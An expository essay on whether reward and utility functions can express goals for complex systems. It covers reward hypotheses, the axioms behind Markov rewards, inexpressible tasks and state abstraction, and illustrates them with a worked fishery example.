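# Can reward functions represent complex social and physical systems?

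## What does it mean to write a goal as a reward function?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step of an agent's interaction with its environment. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, the designer decides what earns a high number and the program searches for behaviour that makes the total large. Economists and decision theorists use a similar rule, the utility function, which gives a number to a whole outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes.

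Rewards for chess are easy to choose: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Researchers have applied the same method to fusion plasmas, road traffic, epidemics and model economies, which are far more complex and where people agree less about what counts as success. Critics doubt that one number per step can represent such systems. Their doubt combines several questions, and separating them requires defining some terms.

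### Agents, environments and returns

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard definitions of an agent and its environment. An agent is a system that receives an observation at each time step and outputs an action. The environment receives the action and responds with the next observation. It includes everything outside the agent's decision-making part, including other agents and the agent's own body, if it has one. For a program that sets a fishing quota, the fish, the boats, the rival fleets and the buyers at the harbour are all part of the environment.

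The state is the condition of the environment at a given moment. The history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to that moment, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. When the current state contains everything about the past that bears on the future, the problem is a Markov decision process, the standard setting in reinforcement learning. Murphy (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that this condition can always be met in principle by enlarging the state to include the past. In practice, the enlarged state may take too much time and memory to work with. The agent may also see only part of the state, as a robot in a maze sees only the stretch of corridor in front of it.

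Rewards arrive one per step, and the return adds them up:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward now, $r_1$ is the reward one step later, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. Murphy explains that the discount factor keeps the total finite when the interaction never ends and puts more weight on early rewards. Discounting by $\gamma$ is also equivalent to assuming a probability of $1-\gamma$ that the interaction will end at the next step. Because most environments involve chance, the agent maximises the expected return, which is the average return over possible futures, weighted by their probability.

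### A fishery with two policies

In a hypothetical fishery, the stock is either healthy or collapsed, and each year the manager chooses moderate or full fishing. The reward is the year's catch.

| Stock this year | Fishing | Reward | Stock next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Moderate | 6 | Healthy |
| Healthy | Full | 10 | Collapsed |
| Collapsed | Either | 0 | Collapsed |

With a discount factor of 0.9, moderate fishing every year returns 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 and so on, which sums to 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60. Full fishing returns 10 in the first year and nothing afterwards, for a total of 10. Delaying the collapse raises the return, but never to 60. For example, ten years of moderate fishing followed by one year of full fishing returns about 42.6. An agent that maximises return therefore fishes moderately every year, although full fishing has the higher reward in any single year. The reward counts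 only fish landed and has no term for conservation. The agent limits its catch because overfishing would destroy the stock and its return includes future catches.

The result depends on the discount factor. The two policies tie at γ = 0.4, where 6 / (1 − γ) equals 10, and below that value the agent does better by taking everything at once. A designer who picks 0.3 instead of 0.9 has therefore stated a different goal, even though the rewards for each catch are the same. If the discount factor is read as the chance that the fishery survives each year, a factor of 0.9 means it lasts ten years on average, and ten years at 6 a year gives 60 again.

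### Reward per step and utility over histories

The fishery has a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state or the latest step. Many goals do not have this form as first stated. Suppose the village wants the fleet to rest for at least one year in every five. Whether a moderate catch this year is acceptable then depends on whether the boats rested in the previous four, and neither the state of the stock nor this year's action contains that information. A utility function over histories can express this goal directly because it scores the whole run of years. A per-step reward can also express it if the state is expanded to include the number of years since the last rest.

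Murphy gives an example from the video game Minecraft. A single frame is rarely enough to tell whether a player has carried out an instruction such as shearing a sheep to obtain wool. MineDojo, a training environment built on the game, therefore uses a reward model trained to score the last several frames together against the text of the instruction.

It is also more natural to define a goal in terms of histories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) defines a goal as a preference ordering over histories or, where chance is involved, over probability distributions of histories. The definition does not mention the environment, which limits the histories an agent can bring about but not which ones are desirable. One can always turn a utility function over histories into rewards by giving the agent, at each step, the change in utility that the step causes.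 These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. However, computing them may require remembering everything that has happened, and a reward that depends only on the latest step exists only if the preferences satisfy a further condition.

A utility function can rank every history and still leave the agent with no best way to act. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal agent, from sums of reward to utilities over whole histories, and gives a short example. An agent may cash in once, at any step t, and receives 1 − 1/t. Cashing in at step 10 gives 0.9 and at step 100 gives 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but never cashing in gives nothing. An optimal policy is guaranteed to exist if the utility function satisfies a continuity condition, which this one violates. Discounting fixes the problem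 in this example. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best time to cash in is step 4.

### Three senses of "represent"

Someone who asks whether a reward function can represent an economy or an ecosystem may be asking about existence, specification or modelling.

A suitable reward function exists if some function puts the outcomes in the right order. In the fishery, this means that the village has a consistent ranking of possible futures, including trade-offs between this year's income and the fish stock its grandchildren inherit, and that numbers can reproduce that ranking. The complexity of the sea doesn't directly prevent this. Currents, spawning and fish prices determine which futures can happen and how likely they are, while the ranking reflects which futures the village prefers. Problems with existence come from those preferences, for example if the villagers disagree or cannot compare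 income with tradition.

Specification is the question of whether anyone can state the ranking in terms of measurable variables. A harbour clerk can weigh the catch, but nobody can count the fish still in the water, so a reward for a healthy stock has to rely on surveys and estimates. A reward for the village's way of life has to rely on even cruder measures. The correct reward function may therefore exist without anyone being able to write it down. Silver and colleagues are fairly relaxed about this difficulty, observing that people can supply rewards directly through ratings, questionnaires or remarks in ordinary language, which can cover "I'll know it when I see it" goals. Human judgement widens the range of goals a designer can state, but it is still a measurement, made by people who see only part of what happened.

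Modelling concerns whether a machine can predict the system well enough to act on the goal. The reward function evaluates what happens in the fishery but contains no information about how fish breed, so the fishery table lists the catches in one column and the stock's response in another. If only the response changes, so that the stock recovers within a year from full fishing, every reward for fishing a healthy stock stays the same. But full fishing every year now returns 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, against 60 for moderate fishing, so full fishing becomes the best policy.

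A very simple reward can therefore go with a very complicated system. Silver and colleagues cite DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which learned the board game Go from a reward of 0 until the last move and then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. That reward contains nothing about openings, shape or endgames, so the program had to learn them through play. Similarly, a reward function doesn't need to describe an economy, so the objection that an economy is too complex for it to describe fails. A separate and more serious objection is that nobody can predict the economy well enough to maximise anything in it.

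### Where the knowledge of the system comes from

An agent still needs knowledge of the dynamics to act well, and reinforcement learning has two broad ways of acquiring it. A model-based method learns to predict the next state and the reward, then plans with those predictions. A model-free method learns by trial and error which actions tend to lead to high returns, without explicitly predicting what happens next. Murphy stresses that both need experience of the environment, and that model-free methods may need a great many interactions to find a good policy. In a game, these interactions take computing time. In the fishery, an agent that starts with no knowledge learns about the collapse only by causing it, and under the table's rules it can't try again. Training in a simulator would avoid that loss, but someone would have to build one that models the collapse correctly.

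Recent theory suggests that capable agents end up with predictive knowledge however they are trained. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives a proof that any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. One can extract this model from the agent's policy, and the model's error falls as the agent gets better or its goals get more complex. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random, though the model one can recover from them is worse. It also lowers the number of goals the agent must be able to achieve.

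These theorems concern only agents that can pursue many different goals. A program that always chooses moderate fishing follows the best policy in the fishery, but an observer could learn almost nothing from it about what full fishing would do. Good performance on one reward is therefore weak evidence that a machine understands the system behind it. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a useful model need only capture the properties relevant to its purpose. The fishery manager needs to know how the stock responds to the catch, but not where each fish swims.

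Lecture slides from McGill University, which share the title *Reward is Enough* with the paper by Silver and colleagues, similarly separate the worry about whether anyone can come up with the right reward function from the worry about whether an agent can maximise it efficiently. The slides describe choosing a reward as surprisingly easy under certain circumstances and leave efficient maximisation as the challenge for researchers. It is plausible that choosing the reward is the easier part in games and small worked problems, but this is much less obvious for a fishery and the village attached to it.

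### Two hypotheses about reward

Two claims with similar names dominate discussion of what rewards can do. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which is that we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. In 2021, Silver and colleagues, including Sutton, proposed the reward-is-enough hypothesis, which is that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving to maximise an agent's reward in its environment.

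According to the reward hypothesis, some stream of numbers captures whatever the fishing village wants, however subtle. Bowling and colleagues show that whether this is true depends on which conditions the village's preferences satisfy. The reward-is-enough hypothesis is about where intelligence comes from. Under this hypothesis, an agent that maximised even a plain reward such as the catch, in a sea as complex as the real one, would have to perceive, remember, plan and deal with rival crews to do well. Researchers dispute whether that is so, and whether it offers a practical way to build such an agent.

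Silver and colleagues warn in a footnote against confusing the two claims, and neither implies the other. If the village had a goal that no reward could express, an agent might still become intelligent by maximising the catch. And even if every goal had a matching reward, agents trained on those rewards might learn only narrow tricks. The claims are connected, however, under the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Bowling and colleagues note that if all goals are rewards and intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

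## Which goals can be written as a reward at all?

In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out the conditions under which assigning one number to each outcome captures a person's preferences, including preferences between gambles. Their theorem is relevant to reinforcement learning because an agent ranks policies by expected return. With a reward, the number must also build up step by step. Designers can do much more about goals that fail only this added requirement than about goals that fail the theorem's conditions.

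### Four conditions on preferences

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Every fishing policy is a lottery because weather and spawning make its results uncertain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed four conditions, or axioms, on preferences between lotteries.

Completeness requires the village to compare every pair of options. If it can afford either a new harbour wall or a new school, it must prefer one or count them as equally good. Transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. If the village prefers cod to herring and herring to mackerel, it must also prefer cod to mackerel.

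Independence requires that a preference between two options stay the same when the same chance of some other outcome is added to both. Suppose the village prefers a certain catch of 100 tonnes to an 80% chance of 150 tonnes. Then suppose there is a 75% chance that a storm will keep the fleet in port, making the catch zero under either plan. The choice is now between a 25% chance of 100 tonnes and a 20% chance of 150 tonnes, and independence requires the village to still prefer the first. Many people switch in such cases, a pattern the economist Maurice Allais drew attention to in 1953.

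If the village prefers a great catch to a fair one and a fair one to a poor one, continuity requires that there be some gamble between great and poor that it finds exactly as good as the fair catch.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function has a higher expected value for whichever lottery the person prefers. The break-even points determine the utilities. If the poor catch has a utility of 0 and the great catch has a utility of 1, a fair catch that ties with a 70% chance of the great one and a 30% chance of the poor one has a utility of 0.7. The scale is arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, because adding a constant to every utility or multiplying them all by a positive number changes no preference.

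### From utilities to rewards

Bowling and colleagues apply the theorem to histories. If preferences satisfy the four axioms, every history h has a utility u(h), so the reward already mentioned, the change in utility at each step, always exists. With t for the next step, made up of an observation and an action, and h·t for the history with that step added, it is

$$r(t;h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$$

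For the village that wants its fleet to rest one year in five, this reward might be the year's catch, minus a penalty if the fleet has not rested in that year or the previous four. Whoever calculates the reward has to consult the record of earlier years, and Bowling and colleagues point out that a bounded agent or observer may be unable to do this for every goal.

A Markov reward r(t) can't draw on that record, so it needs a fifth axiom. To state it, Bowling and colleagues first find a way to compare the strength of preferences without using numbers. Suppose the village prefers A to B by exactly as much as it prefers C to D. In utilities, u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D). Rearranging and halving gives

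$$\tfrac{1}{2}u(A) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(D) = \tfrac{1}{2}u(B) + \tfrac{1}{2}u(C)$$

The village is therefore indifferent between a coin toss for A or D and a coin toss for B or C. With an unevenly weighted coin, the village can similarly express that one gap is, for example, half as large as another.

The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, uses these coins to restrict how a step can affect preferences about what follows it. Each step t must have a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for any two futures A and B, the gap between "t, then A" and "t, then B" is γ(t) times the gap between A and B. In terms of a coin that lands heads with probability p = 1/(1 + γ(t)), and with ~ for indifference, this reads:

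$$p\,(t \cdot A) + (1-p)\,B \;\sim\; p\,(t \cdot B) + (1-p)\,A$$

When γ(t) is 1, this means that if A and B are equally likely, the village does not mind whether step t delays A or B.

The result then takes a few lines. Set the utility of the empty history to 0 and let r(t) be the utility of the step t on its own. Put a history h in place of A and the empty history in place of B, write down the expected utility of each side, and multiply through by 1 + γ(t). What remains is

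$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Applying this formula again to h, and then to what is left of h, produces the discounted sum of rewards. Conversely, any reward and discount of this form produce preferences that satisfy the axioms. Bowling and colleagues call this result the Markov Reward Theorem, which states that a Markov reward captures a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy all five axioms.

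In the theorem, the discount γ is part of the goal and may differ from step to step. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a constant γ of 1 gives a plain sum of the rewards, and a γ of 0 marks the end of an episode. Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the rewards and discounts from the preferences. It sorts histories of one and two steps and searches for their break-even points, so its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible steps. The algorithm is quick for a board game, but an economy has far too many possible steps to list.

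Under the fifth axiom, a step can shrink a later preference or, with γ(t) = 0, erase it, but it can never reverse it. The rule of one rest in five years breaks this axiom, because after a recent rest the village would rather fish, but after four years of fishing it would rather rest. As before, a count of the years since the last rest fixes this. The agent doesn't need to keep the count itself, because Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to cases where a designer observes more than the agent does and passes it the reward.

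### Two fishing banks and an "exclusive or"

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a much smaller example, with two abstract states and two actions, which translates easily into fishing. Each season a boat visits the north bank and then the south bank, whatever the crew does, and at each bank it nets either cod or herring. The village wants one load of each and does not care which bank supplies which. Logicians call this an "exclusive or", a condition that holds when exactly one of two things is true.

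A Markov reward can depend only on the bank where the boat is and the fish it takes there. Let $N_c$ and $N_h$ be the rewards for cod and herring at the north bank, and $S_c$ and $S_h$ the rewards at the south bank.

| North bank | South bank | Return | Wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cod | Herring | $N_c + \gamma S_h$ | Yes |
| Herring | Cod | $N_h + \gamma S_c$ | Yes |
| Cod | Cod | $N_c + \gamma S_c$ | No |
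| Herring | Herring | $N_h + \gamma S_h$ | No |

The returns of the two wanted policies add up to $N_c + N_h + \gamma S_c + \gamma S_h$, and so do the returns of the two unwanted ones. If both wanted policies had higher returns than both unwanted ones, their returns would have a larger sum. But the two sums are equal for every choice of rewards and every discount factor, so no Markov reward makes exactly the two wanted policies best. If the boat shuttles between the banks forever, the weights on the rewards change but the two sums stay equal.

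Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom. The village prefers herring at the south bank if cod is already aboard, and cod if herring is aboard, so changing the first catch reverses its preference about the second. The remedy is again to enlarge the state, this time to include what is in the hold. A reward of 1 at the south bank for whichever fish is missing then expresses the goal.

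Abel and colleagues give another counterexample, in which the acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in what the agent would do in a state it never reaches. No reward function can distinguish them, since they earn the same return. This case is less troubling because the two policies produce identical histories, so a person whose goal concerns what happens has no reason to rank one above the other.

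### Checking whether a task has a reward

Whether a reward can express a task depends on what counts as a task. Abel and colleagues consider three kinds: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of trajectories, which are fixed-length sequences of states and actions. A ranking of trajectories can represent a goal such as reaching a destination safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a halfway point within twenty. Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express in certain environments.

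Whether a task can be written as a reward can depend on whether its acceptable policies must be equally good or only better than the unacceptable ones. Suppose the village accepts every policy except taking herring twice. No Markov reward can make the three acceptable policies tie for best, because the equal sums would then force the fourth policy to tie as well. But a reward of 1 for each load of cod gives the acceptable policies returns of 1 + γ, 1 and γ, all higher than the unacceptable policy's return of 0.

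Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable Markov reward exists. It first computes how often each policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these frequencies, so every requirement on the returns becomes a linear equation or inequality. A linear program, a standard method for optimising under such constraints, then finds the rewards that put the acceptable policies ahead by the widest margin. If that margin is above zero, the algorithm outputs the rewards. Otherwise, no suitable Markov reward exists.

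The program only needs to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state. This is enough because any bad policy can be improved one state at a time until it is optimal, and the last policy before it enters the acceptable set must be one of these neighbours. The computation therefore takes polynomial time, which means the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. This method requires that rewards can take any value. When rewards must come from a finite set of values, Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem is NP-hard, a class for which no efficient method is known.

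They used the test to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. In small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no Markov reward, and this was more common when the acceptable policies were less alike. Inexpressible tasks therefore occur outside contrived puzzles. However, random sets of policies are a poor model of what people want, so we can't use the experiment to estimate how many human goals are inexpressible.

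### Several objectives, risk and what remains possible

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine three families of goals that people plausibly have. They treat a task as an ordering of all policies, and explain that a weaker definition, which only required the reward to make one chosen policy optimal, would be too easy to satisfy. Any policy that picks a fixed action in each state can be made optimal by a Markov reward that gives 1 for the policy's action and 0 for any other. But writing that reward requires already knowing the right behaviour. Training also rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward must rank imperfect policies correctly too.

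Skalse and Abate's first family involves several objectives. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a rule for combining objectives only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum of them. The result parallels a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the utilities of several people. Consider a village that scores policies on income and on fish stock and judges each policy by the lower of its two expected scores. It prefers a policy that scores 4 on both to one that scores 10 on income and 0 on fish stock, or the reverse. No weighted sum with positive weights ranks the policies this way. With equal weights, the balanced policy gets 8 and each lopsided policy gets 10. With unequal weights, one of the lopsided policies does even better.

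A cap on one objective causes similar trouble. Suppose the village maximises expected income while keeping average bycatch, the unwanted species in the nets, within a limit. Plan A earns 1 and sits exactly at the limit. Plan B earns 5 but exceeds the limit by a tonne, so the village chooses A. Now suppose a coin flip decides between plan C, which earns nothing and stays a tonne under the limit, and either A or B. Mixing B with C gives an average income of 2.5 and bycatch exactly at the limit, while mixing A with C earns only 0.5. The village now prefers the mixture with B, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a comparable example to show that capped objectives can violate both independence and continuity.

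*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) applies this point to living things. It accepts that having many drives doesn't defeat the reward hypothesis, since a fixed formula can combine them and the state can carry weights that shift with context. But it objects that drives work as minimal criteria, thresholds to reach rather than quantities to maximise. That objection depends on applying the threshold to an average over possible futures, as the village does with bycatch. Someone who applies the threshold within each future, then averages how good those futures are, still has an ordinary utility function over histories. The same is true if they judge each future by the lower of two scores.

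The second family concerns risk. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a sure 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this caution with a utility function that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root of the total. Ignoring discounting, the sure 5 then has a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an average utility of 1.66. But with the same utility function, a boat that already has 100 tonnes aboard should gamble, because an even chance of 111 or 100 has an average utility of 10.27, while a sure 105 has a utility of 10.25. The right choice depends on the catch so far, but a Markov reward can't depend on it unless the state records it.

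Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return is a rescaled copy of the other. No Markov reward can therefore turn a total into its square root. The paper notes an exception for tree-shaped environments, where only one route leads to each state, so the state reveals the past. Adding the running total to the state works for the same reason. The boat's reward can then be the square root of the new total minus the square root of the old one, which is the same history-based reward r(t;h) as before.

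This kind of caution satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but the switch that Allais described violates the independence axiom. Recording the past catch does not fix that.

Skalse and Abate call their third family modal tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, an agent may be instructed to always be able to return to its starting state, even if it never goes back. They prove that for any given environment, some ordinary reward expresses such a task, but no single reward does so across all environments unless the modal condition makes no real difference.

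In the fishery example, "never leave the stock unable to recover" translates into a penalty for the collapsed state if collapse is permanent. If the stock recovers within a year, the same penalty applies to a harmless state. The designer therefore has to know whether the stock can recover before writing the reward, but reinforcement learning is supposed to work in environments whose dynamics are unknown. Skalse and Abate still see practical value in such instructions, because an agent that avoids risky states as well as unsafe ones has a margin of error if its training simulator underestimated a danger.

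Machines may still be able to pursue these goals. Skalse and Abate point to specialised algorithms for many of them, including some that keep several rewards separate. Vamplew and colleagues go further and argue for such vector rewards in general.

### Values that resist comparison

Philosophers have questioned completeness more directly than the other axioms. Bowling and colleagues cite Ruth Chang's discussion of virtues such as justice and mercy, which people may be unable to compare. Chang observes that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a version of utility theory without completeness, because it is such a strong requirement to place on a person's preferences.

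Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. Suppose the village cannot choose between a fish factory that would make it rich and the small-boat fishing that has shaped its life for centuries. If the villagers found the two equally good, they would choose the factory once it earned an extra hundred coins. If they can't compare the two, they may still be unable to choose. A single utility function can't represent this, because it assigns each option a number. If the numbers are equal, the extra profit makes the factory's number higher, and if they differ, the village had a preference from the start.

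How serious this gap in the village's preferences is depends on what a reward has to do. Abel and colleagues (2021) allow partial orderings and accept a reward if it agrees with every comparison the designer has made. By that standard, the gap is no obstacle and even leaves more rewards to choose from. Bowling and colleagues are stricter and require a reward to reproduce the preferences exactly, so incomplete preferences have no reward. Under either standard, an agent that maximises a single number has to rank the factory against the boats, even though the village never did.

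### Absolute priorities

Some people have the opposite problem and rank one value so far above another that no gain in the lesser makes up for any loss of the greater. Such preferences are called lexicographic because they work like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same.

If the village ranks futures by safety first and income second, and both vary continuously, no single utility scale can represent the ranking. This result is usually traced to the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954. For each level of safety, the utilities from the lowest to the highest income would span an interval on the number line, and the intervals for different levels of safety couldn't overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, but a continuous scale has more levels of safety than there are fractions, so no such utilities exist.

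Chance creates the same difficulty even with a few outcomes. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider an outcome so bad that any probability of it, however small, makes a lottery worse than every safe alternative. This violates continuity, because the lottery jumps from worse to acceptable when the risk reaches zero, with no break-even point. A large penalty only approximates the goal. If the penalty for a drowning is 1,000,000 and the reward for an extra haul is 10, the agent will accept any risk of drowning below 1 in 100,000 to get the extra haul.

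In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that dropping the continuity axiom while keeping the other three turns utilities into lists of numbers, compared entry by entry from the first. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to rewards that arrive step by step. If there is a single infinitely bad outcome, two numbers are enough. The agent first compares the probability of avoiding that outcome and uses expected utility only to break ties. They also prove that, with suitable discounting, a finite problem of this kind still has a best policy that takes a fixed action in each state. Problems with capped objectives, which violate independence, lack that guarantee and may require the agent to act at random.

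Strict priority is a demanding goal, though. Every trip to sea carries some risk of drowning, so a village that put safety before everything would never fish. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that objectives that nobody would trade off against others may be uncommon in practice, and that a simpler single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. For example, with finitely many policies to compare, a large enough penalty will make the safest one score highest.

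### Should a goal satisfy the axioms?

One reply to all these cases is that a goal which breaks the axioms is defective. A villager who prefers cod to herring, herring to mackerel and mackerel to cod would pay a coin for each swap and end up with the original fish and three fewer coins. Bowling and colleagues write that no coherent goal can involve such a cycle. They acknowledge that psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented many departures from the axioms in human behaviour, but they distinguish how people behave in pursuit of a goal from the goal itself. Their theorem presumes that people can state their goals rationally.

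The reply also gives some support to independence. In the village with the bycatch limit, if the coin selects plan B, the boat exceeds the limit by a tonne, and the only justification is that it would have stayed a tonne under if the coin had landed the other way. Bowling and colleagues discuss a principle against this, which they call sequential consistency: what counts as good after a given history should not depend on pasts that never happened.

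The reply is much weaker for completeness. A village's refusal to rank its traditions against its income doesn't by itself expose it to a cycle of choices that leaves it worse off, provided it remembers what it has already turned down. For continuity, the strength of the reply is somewhere in between. People who claim that nothing outweighs safety still go to sea, which suggests that their real preferences have a break-even point between safety and other benefits. But someone could mean the claim literally without being incoherent.

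The debate has moved from whether the reward hypothesis is true to what a designer assumes by using a reward. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) list the hypothesis among three assumptions that they think the field makes too readily. They would discard the other two but ask only for nuance about this one. They argue that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces the goal to obey five axioms and should check whether that is appropriate.

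In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to sentences and preferences to what the sentences mean. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own, and two reward functions with different numbers can express the same goal. On this view, Markov rewards are one of many languages for goals. Abel and Ho list eleven, including constraints, lexicographic rewards, formal logic and small programs that produce rewards, and rate eight of them as more expressive than Markov rewards. Markov rewards remain popular largely because they suit dynamic programming, an efficient way to compute returns by working backwards from later steps.

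Abel and Ho overstate the 2021 theorem in their informal version of it. They say that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express, but the original proves this only for some environments. The stronger claim is false for an environment with one state and two actions, where a reward can make either action best or make both equally good.

### What a richer state can repair

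Adding history to the state lets a designer write a goal as a reward only if the goal has a history-based reward r(t;h). Such a reward exists whenever preferences satisfy the four original axioms, so a goal that breaks only the fifth, such as the rest year, the mixed catch or the cautious boat, has a reward once the state holds enough of the past. The amount of history needed varies a great deal. The rest-year rule needs a counter with five values, but a goal that depended on every detail of twenty years of fishing or resting would need a state that distinguishes over a million histories. Modal goals instead require knowledge of how the environment works.

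Adding memory doesn't help when a goal violates completeness, continuity or independence, because there is no utility function from which to compute the reward. The designer has to change the goal, for example by making a comparison that the village avoided or by putting a finite value on a life, or use something other than a single number. The axioms don't refer to how many parts a system has or how they interact, so a reward can perfectly express a goal for a national economy yet be unable to express one for a fishery with two states.

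## What is lost when a detailed state is replaced by a summary?

Adding a counter or a record of past catches to the state made it possible to express several of the village's goals as reward functions. Designers of large systems usually have to remove detail instead, because nobody can plan over the position of every fish, boat and buyer. They work with a summary, such as whether the fish stock is healthy.

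A state abstraction is a function that maps each detailed state to a summary state. In *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, Abel (2020) describes how the function converts each state the environment produces, so that the agent sees only the result and uses it to learn and act. One of his examples is a wide hallway with an exit at the far end. An agent that tracks its distance along the hallway but ignores its distance from the walls has far fewer states to learn about and can still walk straight to the exit.

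### Counting the merged states

A system with 100 yes-or-no variables has $2^{100}$ states, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. If the reward depends on only five of the variables, it can take at most $2^5 = 32$ different values. For each setting of those five, the other 95 variables can be set in $2^{95}$ ways, about $4 \times 10^{28}$, and the reward is the same for all of them.

A reward that omits 95 variables is not necessarily too crude, because the goal may not depend on them. AlphaZero's reward for Go is the same for every won game, which is harmless because the goal is only to win. If the goal does depend on some of the 95, the reward is a proxy for it, and an agent that maximises the reward may sacrifice whatever the reward leaves out.

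The agent may need to see more variables than the reward uses, because variables that the goal ignores can still matter for prediction. Next year's catch, for example, depends on the fish still in the sea. A designer could find these variables by starting with the five the reward uses, adding every variable that helps to predict one of them, then adding every variable that helps to predict those, and so on. If this process stops at 20 variables, about a million states are enough. In a tightly connected system, it may continue until it includes all 100. The number of states needed therefore depends more on how far the variables influence one another than on how many variables there are.

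### Information loss and value loss

Replacing a detailed state with a summary loses information, because the summary omits some distinctions between states. It can also cause value loss, which is how far the policy chosen from the summary falls short of the best policy, measured by the true goal. Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) observe in *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* that abstraction always discards information, but that this may or may not harm the agent's behaviour.

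The fishery shows that the two losses can differ greatly. Suppose its logbook records whether the stock is healthy and the weekday on which each season opens, which makes 14 possible states. The stock is healthy in 90% of the entries, and all weekdays are equally common. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The weekday carries 2.81 bits, while the condition of the stock carries only 0.47 because it is usually healthy.

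Dropping the weekday from the state does no harm. A given stock and way of fishing lead to the same catch and the same stock next year whatever the weekday, so the best policy doesn't need to depend on it.

Dropping the stock merges healthy and collapsed into a single state, and the designer must decide what reward each action earns there. The usual method is to take a weighted average of the rewards in the detailed states. Suppose the data come from a hundred similar fisheries, ninety healthy and ten collapsed, and that half of each group fish fully for a year while the other half fish moderately. The average catch is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 for full fishing and 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.4 for moderate fishing. The single state always leads back to itself, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the predicted returns are 9 / (1 − 0.9) = 90 and 5.4 / (1 − 0.9) = 54. A planner using these numbers chooses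 full fishing. From a healthy stock, the true returns are 10 for full fishing and 60 for moderate fishing, so the value loss is 50.

| The summary keeps | Bits kept | Value loss from a healthy stock |
|---|---|---|
| Stock and weekday | 3.28 | 0 |
| Stock only | 0.47 | 0 |
| Weekday only | 2.81 | 50 |
| Neither | 0 | 50 |

A more accurate count of healthy fisheries would not help, because the summary omits how this year's fishing affects next year's stock. Whatever share $w$ of the fisheries is healthy, full fishing averages $10w$ and moderate fishing averages $6w$, so full fishing looks better. The value loss grows as the village gives more weight to the future. With a discount factor of 0.99, moderate fishing returns 600 and full fishing still returns 10, a loss of 590.

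The merged state still allows good behaviour, since "always fish moderately" requires no knowledge of the stock. Abel defines value loss by the best policy that the summary can represent, and by that measure the merged fishery loses nothing. He points out that being able to represent a good policy is necessary for learning it but not sufficient. The loss of 50 arises because the planner chooses a different policy when it uses the averaged numbers.

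### Which states can share a summary safely

*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) sorts existing abstraction methods into five types by what states must have in common to be merged. Their later paper, *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, restates the main theorems, which cover planning, where the agent works out a policy from the averaged model, and Q-learning, a model-free method that keeps a running estimate of the return from each action in each state.

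| Merged states must share | Planning on the summary | Q-learning on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards, and the chances of moving to each summary state | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| The return of each action under every policy | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
| The return of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Finds a best policy | Finds a best policy |
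| The best action and its return | Finds a best policy | Ranks a best action highest, though its estimates may never settle |
| The best action only | Can fail | Can fail |

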